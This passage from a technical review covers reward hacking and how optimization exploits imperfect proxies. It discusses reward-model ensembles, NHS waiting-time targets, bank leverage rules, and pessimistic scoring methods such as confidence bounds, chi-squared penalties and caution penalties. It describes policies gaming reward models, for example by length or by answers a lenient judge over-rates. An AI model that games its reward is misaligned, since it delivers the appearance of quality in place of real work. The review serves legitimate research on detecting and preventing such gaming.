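| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, disagreements excluded | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, both changes | 0.364 |

Plain averaging gave a result between those of the two judges. The best ensemble beat the best single judge by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. Liu and colleagues call excluding disagreements the most effective part of the method, which fits the results from the first pair of judges. With the second pair, each change by itself gave a worse result than either judge, and only combining the changes helped.

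This pattern and the results for different exclusion thresholds are odd enough that they may be due to chance. In a test on 1,000 prompts, the Gemini and DeepSeek pair scored 0.314 with no exclusions, 0.273 with 2% of answers excluded and 0.330 with 5% excluded. The drop at 2% is hard to explain unless results vary considerably between training runs. The confidence intervals for HealthBench account for the choice of prompts but not for this variation. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, Liu and colleagues did train with five seeds. The ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, which is not a significant difference.

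GPT-4o-mini was both a training judge and the evaluator on HealthBench, so policies trained with it could have received inflated scores. This bias turned out to be small when Liu and colleagues had a model from another company regrade the answers. The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini alone lost three points, while the ensemble's policy lost less than one and still led the best single-judge policy by 2.3 points.

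Liu and colleagues also looked at what the judges disagreed about, in additional runs that paired GPT-4o-mini with a newer DeepSeek model. One question asked whether doctors may override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow to her mother. The rubric required the answer to say they should not, but the policy answered that overriding her refusal could be justified. GPT-4o-mini gave this answer 4.99 out of 5, and DeepSeek gave it 1.96. GPT-4o-mini was the more generous judge in 99.6% of the excluded cases, so the filter mostly removed answers that a lenient judge had rated highly. Putting the two judges on a better common scale might have achieved part of this. Taking the minimum of the two scores, for which the paper reports no results, would have gone further and given the bone-marrow answer the low rating it deserved.

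Each run lasted only 100 steps, and the scores are for the final policy. The experiment therefore shows that an ensemble can produce a better policy at one level of optimization pressure, but not whether the true score would peak later or fall less with longer training.

### Which differences between judges mattered

Varying the fine-tuning seed makes reward models somewhat diverse, but Eisenstein and colleagues' data show that varying the pretraining adds more diversity. When one of the largest reward models selected the best of 64 summaries, it scored that summary 2.21 points above the average. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by those with different pretraining. An ensemble with shared pretraining would thus reveal less than half of the inflation in the first model's score that models with different pretraining revealed.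 Models with the same pretraining also ranked the same summary first 43% of the time, compared with 26% for models with different pretraining.

Judges from different companies differ in more than their pretraining seed, and using them costs far less than pretraining a model. Liu and colleagues paid $4.46 in fees for their two judges in one training run. Using GPT-4o as the only judge cost $18.42 and produced a worse policy. The two cheaper judges had different strengths. For example, training with DeepSeek gave better results on emergency referrals and communication, while training with GPT-4o-mini gave better results on expressing uncertainty. The best ensemble led in all seven of HealthBench's themes. It is less clear how long such differences will last, since models from different companies also share many errors.

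For the most persistent flaws, the information the judges had mattered more than which models they were. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all learned from the same human comparisons, and separate pretraining didn't stop them from rewarding length and lists. The judges on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel came from three companies, yet without the rubric each preferred the earlier policy on about 70% of prompts. Removing the rubric changed the verdict far more than replacing one company's model with another's.

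Once developers know about a shared flaw, they can also correct it directly. With GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, 43% of the policy's answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment reached the 4,000-character limit. A simple length penalty reduced this share to 0.2% and raised the score on 1,000 HealthBench prompts from 0.296 to 0.314.

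## Several measures at once in hospitals, firms and banks

The members of a reward-model ensemble all estimate the same quantity, but a hospital's measures usually cover different things, such as waiting times and infections. Hospital managers know which measures are used and can choose where to assign staff, so the rule for combining the scores affects how much effort each area gets.

### Averages and floors

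A weighted composite adds or averages the scores, so a gain on one measure can make up for a loss on another. Floors prevent this when a score falls below the minimum set for its measure, however high the other scores are. They work much like taking the minimum in an ensemble.

Suppose a hospital scores 40 out of 100 on both waiting times and safety. It can hire up to 12 nurses, each of whom adds either 5 points to the waiting-time score or 2.5 points to the safety score. The table shows the hospital's best choice under each of three rules.

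| Rule | Nurses on waiting times | Nurses on safety | Waiting-time score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the average | 12 | 0 | 100 | 40 |
| Maximize the lower score | 4 | 8 | 60 | 60 |
| Reach 50 on both | 2 | 4 | 50 | 50 |

Under the average, the hospital assigns no nurses to safety because each nurse earns more points elsewhere. Changing the weights doesn't produce a balance either. Once safety counts more than twice as much as waiting times, the hospital moves all 12 nurses to safety and the scores become 40 and 70. (Real hospitals would respond less abruptly, since the first nurse assigned to a problem usually helps more than the twelfth.) The floors do produce a balance, but they give the hospital no reason to hire the other six nurses.

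England's current hospital ratings combine averaging with a hard limit. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework 2026/27* covers trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals, ambulances and other services. Each trust gets a score from 1 (best) to 4 on every metric, and the almost unweighted average of these scores determines which of four segments it is placed in. Trusts with an average below 1.94 go in the top segment, and those above 2.77 go in the bottom one. However, a trust with a financial deficit can't be placed above the third segment, however good its other results are.

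In NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* results for the last quarter of 2025/26, 108 trusts were in deficit, but the cap made no difference to those whose average would have put them in the third or fourth segment anyway. Twelve trusts had come out of deficit since the previous quarter, and six moved up because the cap no longer applied to them. NHS Providers, which represents the trusts, considers the cap too blunt.

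### Effort that nobody measures

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they can measure part of a job well. They give the example of a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking. A bonus for test scores may make teachers work harder on basic skills, but it also takes time away from everything else they do.

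In their model, a worker divides effort between a measured and an unmeasured task. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of an extra hour on the measured task, and B₂ the value of an extra hour on the unmeasured one. For each extra hour that a bonus brings to the measured task, the worker spends s fewer hours on the other. If the measure is exact, the model's formula for the best bonus per hour comes down to

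bonus = B₁ − s·B₂.

With B₁ = £30, B₂ = £20 and s = 0.5, the employer should pay a bonus of £20 instead of £30. At s = 1.5 the best bonus is zero. If the two tasks support each other, s is negative and the bonus should be more than £30. Errors in the measure make pay depend partly on luck, so the bonus should be lower if the worker dislikes risk.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe an extreme case in which a homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. Suppose the contractor finds an hour spent on either equally hard. Any bonus for punctuality then moves all his effort to punctuality, and if a job done without care is worthless, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price. This result assumes that people willingly do some work without a bonus, which many earlier models did not assume.

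A new measure therefore helps mainly if it covers a task that the existing ones neglect. A second test of basic skills would make teachers' bonuses depend less on luck, but it would not encourage creative thinking. A usable measure of creative thinking would let the school reward both, and offer a stronger bonus for basic skills without leading teachers to neglect creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay by the piece often also monitor quality closely.

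Where no such measure exists, an employer can weaken the rewards or split the job, giving the measurable tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Holmstrom and Milgrom found some evidence of weaker rewards in fast-food chains. Franchisees, who own their outlets, paid royalties of at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentive pay. A franchisee has a stake in the outlet's long-term value, but a manager on a strong sales bonus might neglect it. The difference in pay fits the theory but does not rule out other explanations.

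### Star ratings and the four-hour target

From 2001 the English health service gave each trust a star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror", because the government published the ratings and managers with poor results risked losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no such ratings, which allows a rough comparison. By March 2003, according to official figures, almost no patients on English waiting lists had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In English accident and emergency departments, the share of patients who stayed more than four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

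Some of the improvement existed only in the records. Ambulances were supposed to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, and inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside A&E until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Others met a target for finding patients a bed by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds. For 2004/05, official figures showed 96% of A&E patients seen within four hours, but only 77% of patients surveyed reported this.

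Other trusts met a target by neglecting work the target did not cover. One major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. The 50 or so targets also gave little information about clinical quality. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care.

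Bevan and Hood could not estimate how common gaming was because nobody systematically audited the data. The investigations they cite found gaming in 7% to 33% of the organizations examined. Site visits or outside pressure exposed several of these cases, and Bevan and Hood recommend better audits and some random inspection.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, judged the four-hour target much more favourably. They used data from all 155 English hospital trusts between 2003 and 2006 to look for two kinds of harm: less effort on things the target did not measure, and gaming that made waits look shorter than they were. Waiting times fell sharply, and they found no evidence of either harm.

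The two studies conflict directly only over A&E, where Bevan and Hood list five kinds of gaming. Bevan and Hood collected cases from inspections and inquiries up to 2004, while Kelman and Friedman looked for statistical effects across the country. Gaming that a minority of hospitals use occasionally could barely show up in national data, but serious harm to most hospitals' other work should have been easier to detect.

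A later study, *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2018), found that the four-hour target brought both distortion and benefit. It used hospital records from 2011 to 2013, which show a large spike in patients leaving A&E right at the four-hour mark. The study estimated how waits would have been distributed without the target and attributed the difference to the target. Patients affected by the target waited 19 minutes less. Doctors also ordered more tests and admitted more patients to wards, often, it seems, just to meet the target, since these extra inpatients received little further treatment. The extra admissions raised government payments to hospitals for inpatient care by about 5%.

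Yet deaths within 30 days fell by 14% among the affected patients. Gruber and colleagues think the shorter waits were responsible, not the admissions, because the effect on deaths differed between more and less severely ill patients, and so did the target's effect on their waits. The effect on deaths did not vary with how crowded the wards were, which mainly affected whether doctors admitted someone. The estimate assumes that the patients staff hurried through were otherwise similar to the rest, and the records showed no differences between them. It covers only the effect of the deadline, not of the new computer systems and staff that hospitals had introduced to meet it.

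So the target did distort decisions, as Bevan and Hood argued, but in A&E the main harm seems to have been extra spending rather than extra deaths. Elsewhere the effects may be worse. OHE, a British health-economics institute, reports a study of 161 trusts in which shorter average waits were associated with more readmissions. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if faster treatment meant worse care. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model may explain part of the contrast. Seeing an emergency patient sooner is often good medicine, whereas in the eye clinic every appointment for a new patient could take the place of a follow-up.

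### A second, cruder rule for banks

Bank regulation is an unusually clear example, because regulators added one simple proxy to one complicated one. The goal is a bank that can survive its losses, and both proxies compare its capital (roughly the money its owners stand to lose first) with its assets. The complicated proxy, the risk-weighted ratio, divides capital by assets, counting safe assets for less than risky ones. The simple one, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total exposure, with no adjustment for risk.

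Each proxy for a bank's financial strength has its own loophole. In 1981, US regulators introduced uniform capital requirements that ignored risk. By 1987 Paul Volcker, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, was warning that they encouraged some banks to hold fewer safe assets. Requirements that weighted assets by risk then became the main standard. From 2004, international rules let very large banks estimate the risks with their own models, and evidence later emerged that such banks were overstating their risk-weighted strength. After the financial crisis, regulators brought back a limit that ignores risk, the leverage limit, to use alongside the risk weights.

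The Bank of England's *The dog and the frisbee* (2012) summarizes a speech by Andrew Haldane, then its executive director for financial stability, and his colleague Vasileios Madouros. In their tests, simple measures such as the leverage ratio predicted crises better than either complex risk-weighted models or combinations of many indicators. Haldane argued that complex rules rely on models that fit past data too closely and lead people to tailor their decisions to the rules. He suggested giving the leverage ratio the same standing as the risk-weighted ratio.

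That record doesn't show how well the ratio works as a binding target. The old US leverage rule rarely constrained banks, so they had little reason to work around it.

In an invented example, a bank must hold capital equal to at least 8% of its risk-weighted assets and, under a leverage limit, at least 5% of its total assets. It owns $500 billion in government bonds with a risk weight of zero and $500 billion in loans with a weight of 100%. The risk-weighted rule requires $40 billion in capital and the leverage limit requires $50 billion, so the leverage limit constrains the bank. With $50 billion in capital, the bank can exchange $125 billion of bonds for loans before the risk-weighted rule requires more. If the leverage limit were the only rule, the bank could exchange all its bonds.

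Choi, Holcomb and Morgan (2018), in *Bank Leverage Limits and Regulatory Arbitrage*, tested whether large US banks responded in this way. They compared the 15 banks subject to the new leverage requirement with the 18 next largest, before and after regulators settled its details in September 2014. At the end of 2013, all the covered banks had at least two percentage points to spare under the risk-weighted rule, but six fell short of the leverage requirement.

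After September 2014, the average yield on the covered banks' securities rose by about 0.4 percentage points relative to the other banks, although the limit did not take effect until 2018. Data on more than 75,000 securities suggest that the covered banks bought riskier ones and did not just sell safe ones. Choi and colleagues found no such shift in loans. Their summary, *Leverage Ratio Arbitrage All Over Again* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020), suggests that buying different securities may be cheaper and more predictable than finding new borrowers.

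The banks did not clearly become riskier overall. Choi and colleagues checked share-price volatility, the cost of insuring against a bank's default and a standard score of its distance from insolvency, and found no conclusive increase in risk in any of them. The most constrained banks had also raised more capital, so the extra capital and the riskier securities may have offset each other. Choi and colleagues conclude that the rule limited leverage but did not seem to make banks safer. They report that Acosta Smith, Grill and Lang found a similar shift to riskier assets in Europe, but no increase in overall risk. The US comparison covered only 33 banks, so it could have missed a modest change in either direction.

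### The price of more measures

Adding measures weakens the incentive to improve each one. In an unweighted average of 25 metrics, improving one by a point changes the result by only 0.04. A trust may therefore reasonably ignore a metric that is expensive to improve, even if it matters a great deal to patients. Manheim adds that complex metrics burden both participants and evaluators, and may motivate people less.

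Averaging several measures also makes the result harder to interpret. NHS England acknowledges that its averages can hide a trust's strengths and weaknesses, so it publishes separate scores for areas such as patient safety. In the last quarter of 2025/26, 48 trusts changed segment for reasons unrelated to the deficit cap, but only 18 had a change in their average score that NHS England considered likely to be significant.

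Floors on each measure keep all of them important, but every additional floor gives a hospital another chance to fail by accident. If measurement error gives a sound hospital a 5% chance of missing any one floor, and the errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of missing at least one of ten. A regulator can make this less likely by lowering the floors, but will then catch fewer unsafe hospitals.

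## Pessimism: ranking options by a lower confidence bound

A lower confidence bound is the estimated value minus a margin that grows with the estimate's uncertainty. Ranking options by this bound is the simplest form of pessimism. Unlike an average or a floor, the bound accounts for whether a hospital's score is based on fifty patients or fifty thousand.

Suppose option A is estimated at 10, give or take 1, and option B at 14, give or take 6. B has the higher estimate, but its lower bound is 8 and A's is 9, so a pessimistic chooser takes A. Someone willing to take more risk might halve both margins, which raises the lower bounds to 9.5 for A and 11 for B, and would then choose B. A has the higher lower bound only if both margins are more than 80% of their stated size.

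### Why the bound protects the chooser

Write v(x) for the true value of option x, e(x) for its estimate and m(x) for its margin. Assume that every true value lies within its margin, so it is never more than m(x) away from e(x). Let p be the option with the highest lower bound, and s the option with the highest true value. Then:

- v(p) ≥ e(p) − m(p), because p's true value lies within its margin
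- e(p) − m(p) ≥ e(s) − m(s), because p has the highest lower bound
- e(s) − m(s) ≥ v(s) − 2m(s), because the estimate for s is at most m(s) too low

Together these give v(s) − v(p) ≤ 2m(s), so the pessimistic choice is worse than the best option by at most twice the best option's margin. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets* (Li, Ma and Srebro, 2022) uses essentially this argument to analyse a family of pessimistic rules. The bound doesn't depend on the other options' margins, so their estimates can be very wrong as long as their margins are wide enough to cover the errors.

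For the option g with the highest plain estimate, the same steps give only v(s) − v(g) ≤ m(s) + m(g). The margin m(g) can be huge, and the option with the highest estimate tends to have a large error. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) describes how a few options with little data can mislead a chooser in this way. For example, suppose one option is worth 1 and has been measured 100 times, while 1,000 other options are worth 0 and have been measured once each. If every measurement has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the good option's average has a standard error of 0.1 and the other estimates have a standard error of 1. The highest estimate among the worthless options will be about 3.24, so someone choosing by the plain estimate will almost certainly pick one of them.

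A margin of four standard errors covers all 1,001 true values with a probability of about 94%. The good option's lower bound is then about 0.6, and the highest lower bound among the others is about −0.8. With a million worthless options, the highest estimate rises to about 4.9, and covering all the true values with the same probability takes a margin of 5.4 standard errors. The good option still ranks first, with a lower bound of about 0.5 against about −0.5 for the highest of the others. Searching through more options therefore requires only slightly wider margins.

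### From medical records to human preferences

Jin and colleagues developed the idea for offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a fixed set of records and can't try anything new. For example, it might learn how to treat patients from electronic health records. Their method works backwards from the last decision. At each step it estimates the value of every action from the records, subtracts a margin, and uses the reduced values to evaluate the step before. The learned policy falls short of the best one by at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best policy would take, so the records can be thin everywhere else.

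When a system can experiment, many algorithms add such a margin to the estimate so that the system tries uncertain actions and learns about them. Jin and colleagues subtracted it instead. They also proved that some of the remaining loss is unavoidable. If rewards and the effects of actions depend linearly on known features, no method can improve on their guarantee by more than a factor that depends on the number of features and steps.

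*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) applies pessimism to preference data. It assumes that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights. Human comparisons narrow the weights to a set of plausible values, and the method scores each policy by its lowest average reward over that set. Because comparisons give information only about differences in reward, the margin of error on an absolute reward could be unlimited. The method therefore scores policies relative to a reference point, and the paper suggests choosing one whose features are common in the data.

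They also constructed a case with four possible answers in which choosing by the plain estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) extends the approach to best-of-n sampling, with a guarantee that depends on how well the data cover the best answers.

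### One formula for cautious ensembles

With an ensemble, the spread of the members' scores can supply the margin. The mean minus the standard deviation, which Eisenstein and colleagues tested, is a lower confidence bound of this kind. The minimum and the variance penalty look like separate rules, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive both of them, and the mean, from one formula:

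cautious score = −b log E[exp(−r/b)]

Here E is the average over the plausible scores r for an answer, and a smaller b means more caution. The formula describes a game in which an imaginary opponent reweights the scores to make the result as low as possible. The result is the reweighted average plus b times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. When b is very large, the KL term keeps the weights close to the original ones, and the cautious score is close to the mean. As b approaches zero, the opponent puts all the weight on the lowest score, and the cautious score approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b, which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2b).

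Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten members score an answer 2 and the other two score it −1. The mean is 1.4 and the variance is 1.44.

| b | Formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2b) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| 0.25 | −0.60 | −1.48 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −5.80 |

At b = 1, the opponent raises the weight of the two low scores from 20% to 83%. The variance penalty is milder here because variance is the same whether the outlying scores are low or high. At b = 0.25, the variance penalty becomes too harsh and gives −1.48, which is below every member's score and so couldn't result from any reweighting of the ten scores.

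Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles. The exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when b is small, and the shape of the distribution is hard to estimate from a few members. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set b equal to the weight of the KL penalty used in training, although the two constants serve different purposes.

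Changing both signs gives b log E[exp(r/b)], which raises the score of an uncertain answer. For the same ensemble, the score is 1.79 at b = 1. Hahami and colleagues derive this optimistic version from a Bayesian interpretation of the training objective. Pessimism is therefore an extra safeguard that a developer chooses because the optimizer may exploit errors, and it doesn't follow from uncertainty alone.

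### Distance from the starting policy as a margin

Penalties for moving away from the starting policy can act as pessimism without explicit margins. The starting policy often wrote the answers that people compared, so the reward model has little data on answers that this policy rarely gives. Zhu and colleagues see their analysis as a rationale for such penalties. In effect, a KL penalty with weight w subtracts w·log(π/π₀) from an answer's reward, where π/π₀ is how many times as likely the answer has become. An answer that has become 100 times as likely loses 4.6w.

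Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that this margin is too small. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting policy's answers, and let C be the average of π/π₀ over the new policy's answers. Then

average error on the new policy's answers ≤ √(C · ε²).

This holds because the average error under the new policy equals an average under the old one, with each error multiplied by π/π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, that average is at most the square root of the product of the mean of (π/π₀)² and the mean squared error, both under the old policy. The mean of (π/π₀)² under the old policy equals the mean of π/π₀ under the new one, which is C. Researchers call C a coverage coefficient, although a high value means poor coverage. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two policies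 differ.

Best-of-n sampling shows how the two measures differ. The winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so C is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. Increasing n from 100 to 10,000 raises the KL divergence from 3.6 to 8.2 nats but raises the bound on the average error tenfold.

Huang and colleagues give an example with four possible answers and n comparisons. When n = 1,000, the starting policy gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, with probability 1 in 2,000. The rest of the time, it gives a fourth answer, also worth 0. There is about a 14% chance that the comparisons include neither rare answer. The reward model is then trained on no data that distinguishes the two, and it may score the worthless one at 1 and the good one at 0.

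Suppose it does, and the penalty has a weight of 0.05. The best policy under a KL penalty gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time and earns an average true reward of 0.02. The best policy under a chi-squared penalty with the same weight gives that answer only 0.6% of the time and earns 0.50. The KL penalty weights answers exponentially, so a one-point lead in reward multiplies an answer's odds by e²⁰, or about 485 million. Under the chi-squared penalty, probability grows only linearly with reward, and no answer can become more than 21 times as likely as before.

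However, the two penalties aren't equally strict at the same weight. In this example, raising the KL weight to 0.15 brings the true reward back to 0.47. Huang and colleagues constructed a more elaborate case in which no KL weight works well, and that is stronger evidence against the KL penalty.

Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into direct preference optimization, which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They add π/π₀ to the log(π/π₀) term in the original method. With a well-chosen weight, the guarantee then depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every policy that training might reach. But the ideal weight depends on unknown quantities, and they say it is unclear how to choose it from the data.

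In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) make the opposite criticism, that KL penalties restrict the policy too much. Both criticisms can be right, because a KL penalty discourages harmless changes of wording, on which the reward model may be reliable, but still allows a large increase in the probability of a few bad answers. Miao and colleagues measure distance in the reward model's internal representation of answers. Their penalty grows as an answer moves away from the starting model's typical answers, and it grows faster in directions where those answers vary little. They prove that using this penalty is equivalent to optimizing a pessimistic objective within that representation. The margin that Jin and colleagues use for linear problems has a similar form, since it is also larger in directions where the data vary little.

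### The loss that no method can avoid

Better penalties can't make up for missing information. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, consider any method that can draw answers from a starting policy, see how likely each one was, and score it with an imperfect reward model. For any such method and any C of at least 16 that the starting policy allows, they prove that there is a case in which the method falls short of some policy with a coverage coefficient of at most C by at least

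¼ · √(C · ε²).

To see where this limit comes from, suppose ten kinds of unusual answer each make up 1% of the starting policy's output. One kind is better than everything else by 0.2, but the reward model gives all answers the same score. Its mean squared error is only 0.01 × 0.2² = 0.0004, so it looks accurate. But a method that has to guess among the ten kinds will miss the good one nine times out of ten, losing 0.18 on average. A policy that always gives the good kind has C = 100, and √(100 × 0.0004) = 0.2. The theorem's guaranteed loss for these values is only 0.05 because it covers every starting policy and every method.

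To lower this limit, a developer needs a more accurate reward model or a starting policy that gives good answers more often. Halving the typical error ε halves the limit, and so does making the good answers four times as common.

A chi-squared penalty with the right weight matches the limit up to a constant factor, but best-of-n sampling generally can't. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but it also exposes the choice to larger errors, which can add as much as √(n · ε²) to the loss. Even with the best n, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3) instead of ε. For ε = 0.001, that means 0.01 instead of 0.001, ignoring constants. Best-of-n comes close to the limit if the policy it is meant to match makes no answer far more likely than the starting policy does.

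Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by setting the degree of caution independently of the number of answers drawn, n. Their method first uses the n answers to set a threshold, then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its proxy score exceeds that threshold. Because the weight of the penalty is fixed, the guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

### Honest margins

The proof of the basic guarantee requires only that the chosen option is not overrated by more than its margin and that the best option is not underrated by more than its own. But the optimizer's choice isn't known in advance, so in practice every option's margin must be large enough to cover the error in its estimate. An optimizer that maximizes the lower bound will favor options whose margins are too small, just as it would otherwise favor options with inflated estimates. In the example with 1,000 worthless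 options, margins of 0.4 instead of 4 would give the most overrated of them a lower bound of 2.8, far above the good option's 0.6.

Margins are hardest to get right far from the data, where the members of Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles could all be wrong together. Training may also make reward models' uncertainty less reliable. Hahami and colleagues point out that the usual training data record only which answer won, so a preference held with 51% confidence looks the same as one held with 99%.

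Pessimism also cannot correct an error that every model in the plausible set shares. Li and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the true reward lies within the set. Zhu and colleagues assume that the reward is linear in the chosen features, so if accuracy is not among those features, caution about the weights cannot add it. The unifying formula has the same limitation as the rules it combines. Even a perfect set would describe only what labellers choose, which may differ from what people want.

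### What caution costs

In the opening example, A's true value lies between 9 and 11, and B's between 8 and 20. Choosing A could lose as much as 11 points relative to B, whereas choosing B could lose at most 3 relative to A. The guarantee still holds, because its limit on the loss is 12 if B is the better option, but it is strong only when the best option is familiar.

Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, made a similar point about choosing from a finite set of options with noisy payoffs. They showed that subtracting a margin from each option's estimated payoff, adding one and using none are all optimal by the usual worst-case standard. To justify pessimism, they had to introduce a standard that accounts for how hard it is to estimate the best option's value in each problem.

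Pessimism doesn't improve average results either if problems really are drawn from the assumed prior distribution. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, in that case, choosing the option with the highest expected value given the data does at least as well on average as any other rule. If A's 10 and B's 14 are such expected values, B is worth 4 more than A on average.

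This result depends on the prior. If true values are normally distributed around 0 with variance 1, the option that scored 3.24 on its only measurement has an expected value of 1.62, compared with 0.99 for the well-measured option. If the variance is 0.1, the expected values are 0.29 and 0.91, so the well-measured option is better. Someone who has a trustworthy prior and cares only about the average therefore doesn't need a separate margin. Pessimism is useful when nobody has such a prior, or when a bad outcome matters more than a missed opportunity. Both conditions often hold for a policy that has moved far from its training data.

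Caution can also perpetuate itself, because a pessimistic chooser who learns only from past choices will keep taking A and never learn enough about B to shrink its margin. Similarly, a policy held close to its starting point will produce few of the unusual answers that people would need to judge before the reward model could score them reliably. When more data can be collected, Zhu and colleagues suggest the opposite strategy of asking people to compare the pairs of answers that past comparisons cover least well.

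## Experiments with pessimistic scoring

An ensemble needs several reward models to produce margins, so researchers have also tested pessimistic methods that need only one. Most of these tests use models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and old benchmarks such as GSM8K, a 2021 set of school mathematics problems, nearly all of which current models solve. Such tests can show whether a mechanism works, but not how well it would protect a current system.

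### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

In reinforcement learning, developers sometimes encourage exploration by rewarding a system for reaching situations that a second network predicts badly, because a large prediction error suggests something new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign and treat the error as a reason for distrust. Their method, which they call caution, works as follows:

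1. Take the internal features that the reward model computes for an answer in its first ten layers.
2. Train a small network to predict these features, using answers that the policy wrote to ordinary prompts. This requires no human labels.
3. For each new answer, measure the squared difference between the predicted and actual features.
4. Subtract a multiple of this difference from the reward, and pick the answer with the highest result.

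Yu and colleagues tested caution in best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a small open reward model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K and also applied it to MATH-500, which has harder math problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best n and at n = 512.

| Benchmark | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
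|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, caution raised peak accuracy and cut the drop that followed from almost 8 points to 1.5. (The paper's text describes accuracy as rising throughout, which doesn't fit these figures.) Caution helped less on problems unlike those the predictor was trained on. The drop shrank by about half on BigBench-Hard and by a quarter on MATH-500, where the differences are not much larger than the margins of error.

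On both of these benchmarks the penalty worked better without the reward. On BigBench-Hard at n = 512, adding the reward model's score to the penalty halved the accuracy, from 22.1% to 11.0%. The reward model was therefore worse than uninformative there, since the answers it scored highest were wrong more often than answers that merely looked typical. Picking the most typical answer did help, reaching 22.9% accuracy. A single draw can't have been right much more than 17.3% of the time, because all three rules return the same answer at n = 1. The right size of the penalty thus depends on how reliable the reward model is on a given task, which a developer can only find out by checking some answers against the truth.

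On one GSM8K question, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first out of 1,000, even though it didn't give its result in the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Yu and colleagues observe that most answers to easy problems contain the right number but some ignore the format, and that the penalty filters out those that do. A simple format check could therefore have achieved part of the gain on GSM8K.

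The choice of features mattered a great deal. When Yu and colleagues had the predictor imitate a randomly initialized network instead of the reward model, accuracy at n = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty weight. Surprisingly, larger predictors had about half the prediction error of smaller ones but gave lower accuracy at n = 512 (78–80%, compared with 81–82%). Yu and colleagues think the larger networks also became too good at predicting the features of unusual answers, which made them worse at detecting those answers.

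They also prove that caution beats plain best-of-n in a simplified model, where the reward model is accurate for some features of an answer and arbitrarily wrong for others. As n grows, caution approaches the full achievable reward, while best-of-n approaches only a fixed fraction of it. However, everything in this model is linear and normally distributed, so the true reward under best-of-n can't rise and then fall. The theorem therefore supports caution as a remedy for noise but doesn't cover the collapse seen on BigBench-Hard.

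### Accepting answers at random

The rejection-sampling method of Huang and colleagues leaves the scores alone and changes how they determine the choice. It has one setting, β, for the degree of caution:

1. Draw n answers and score them.
2. Find the threshold at which the average excess over it, counting lower scores as zero, equals β.
3. Go through the answers and accept each with a probability proportional to its excess over the threshold. An answer with the maximum possible score is always accepted.
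4. Return the first accepted answer.

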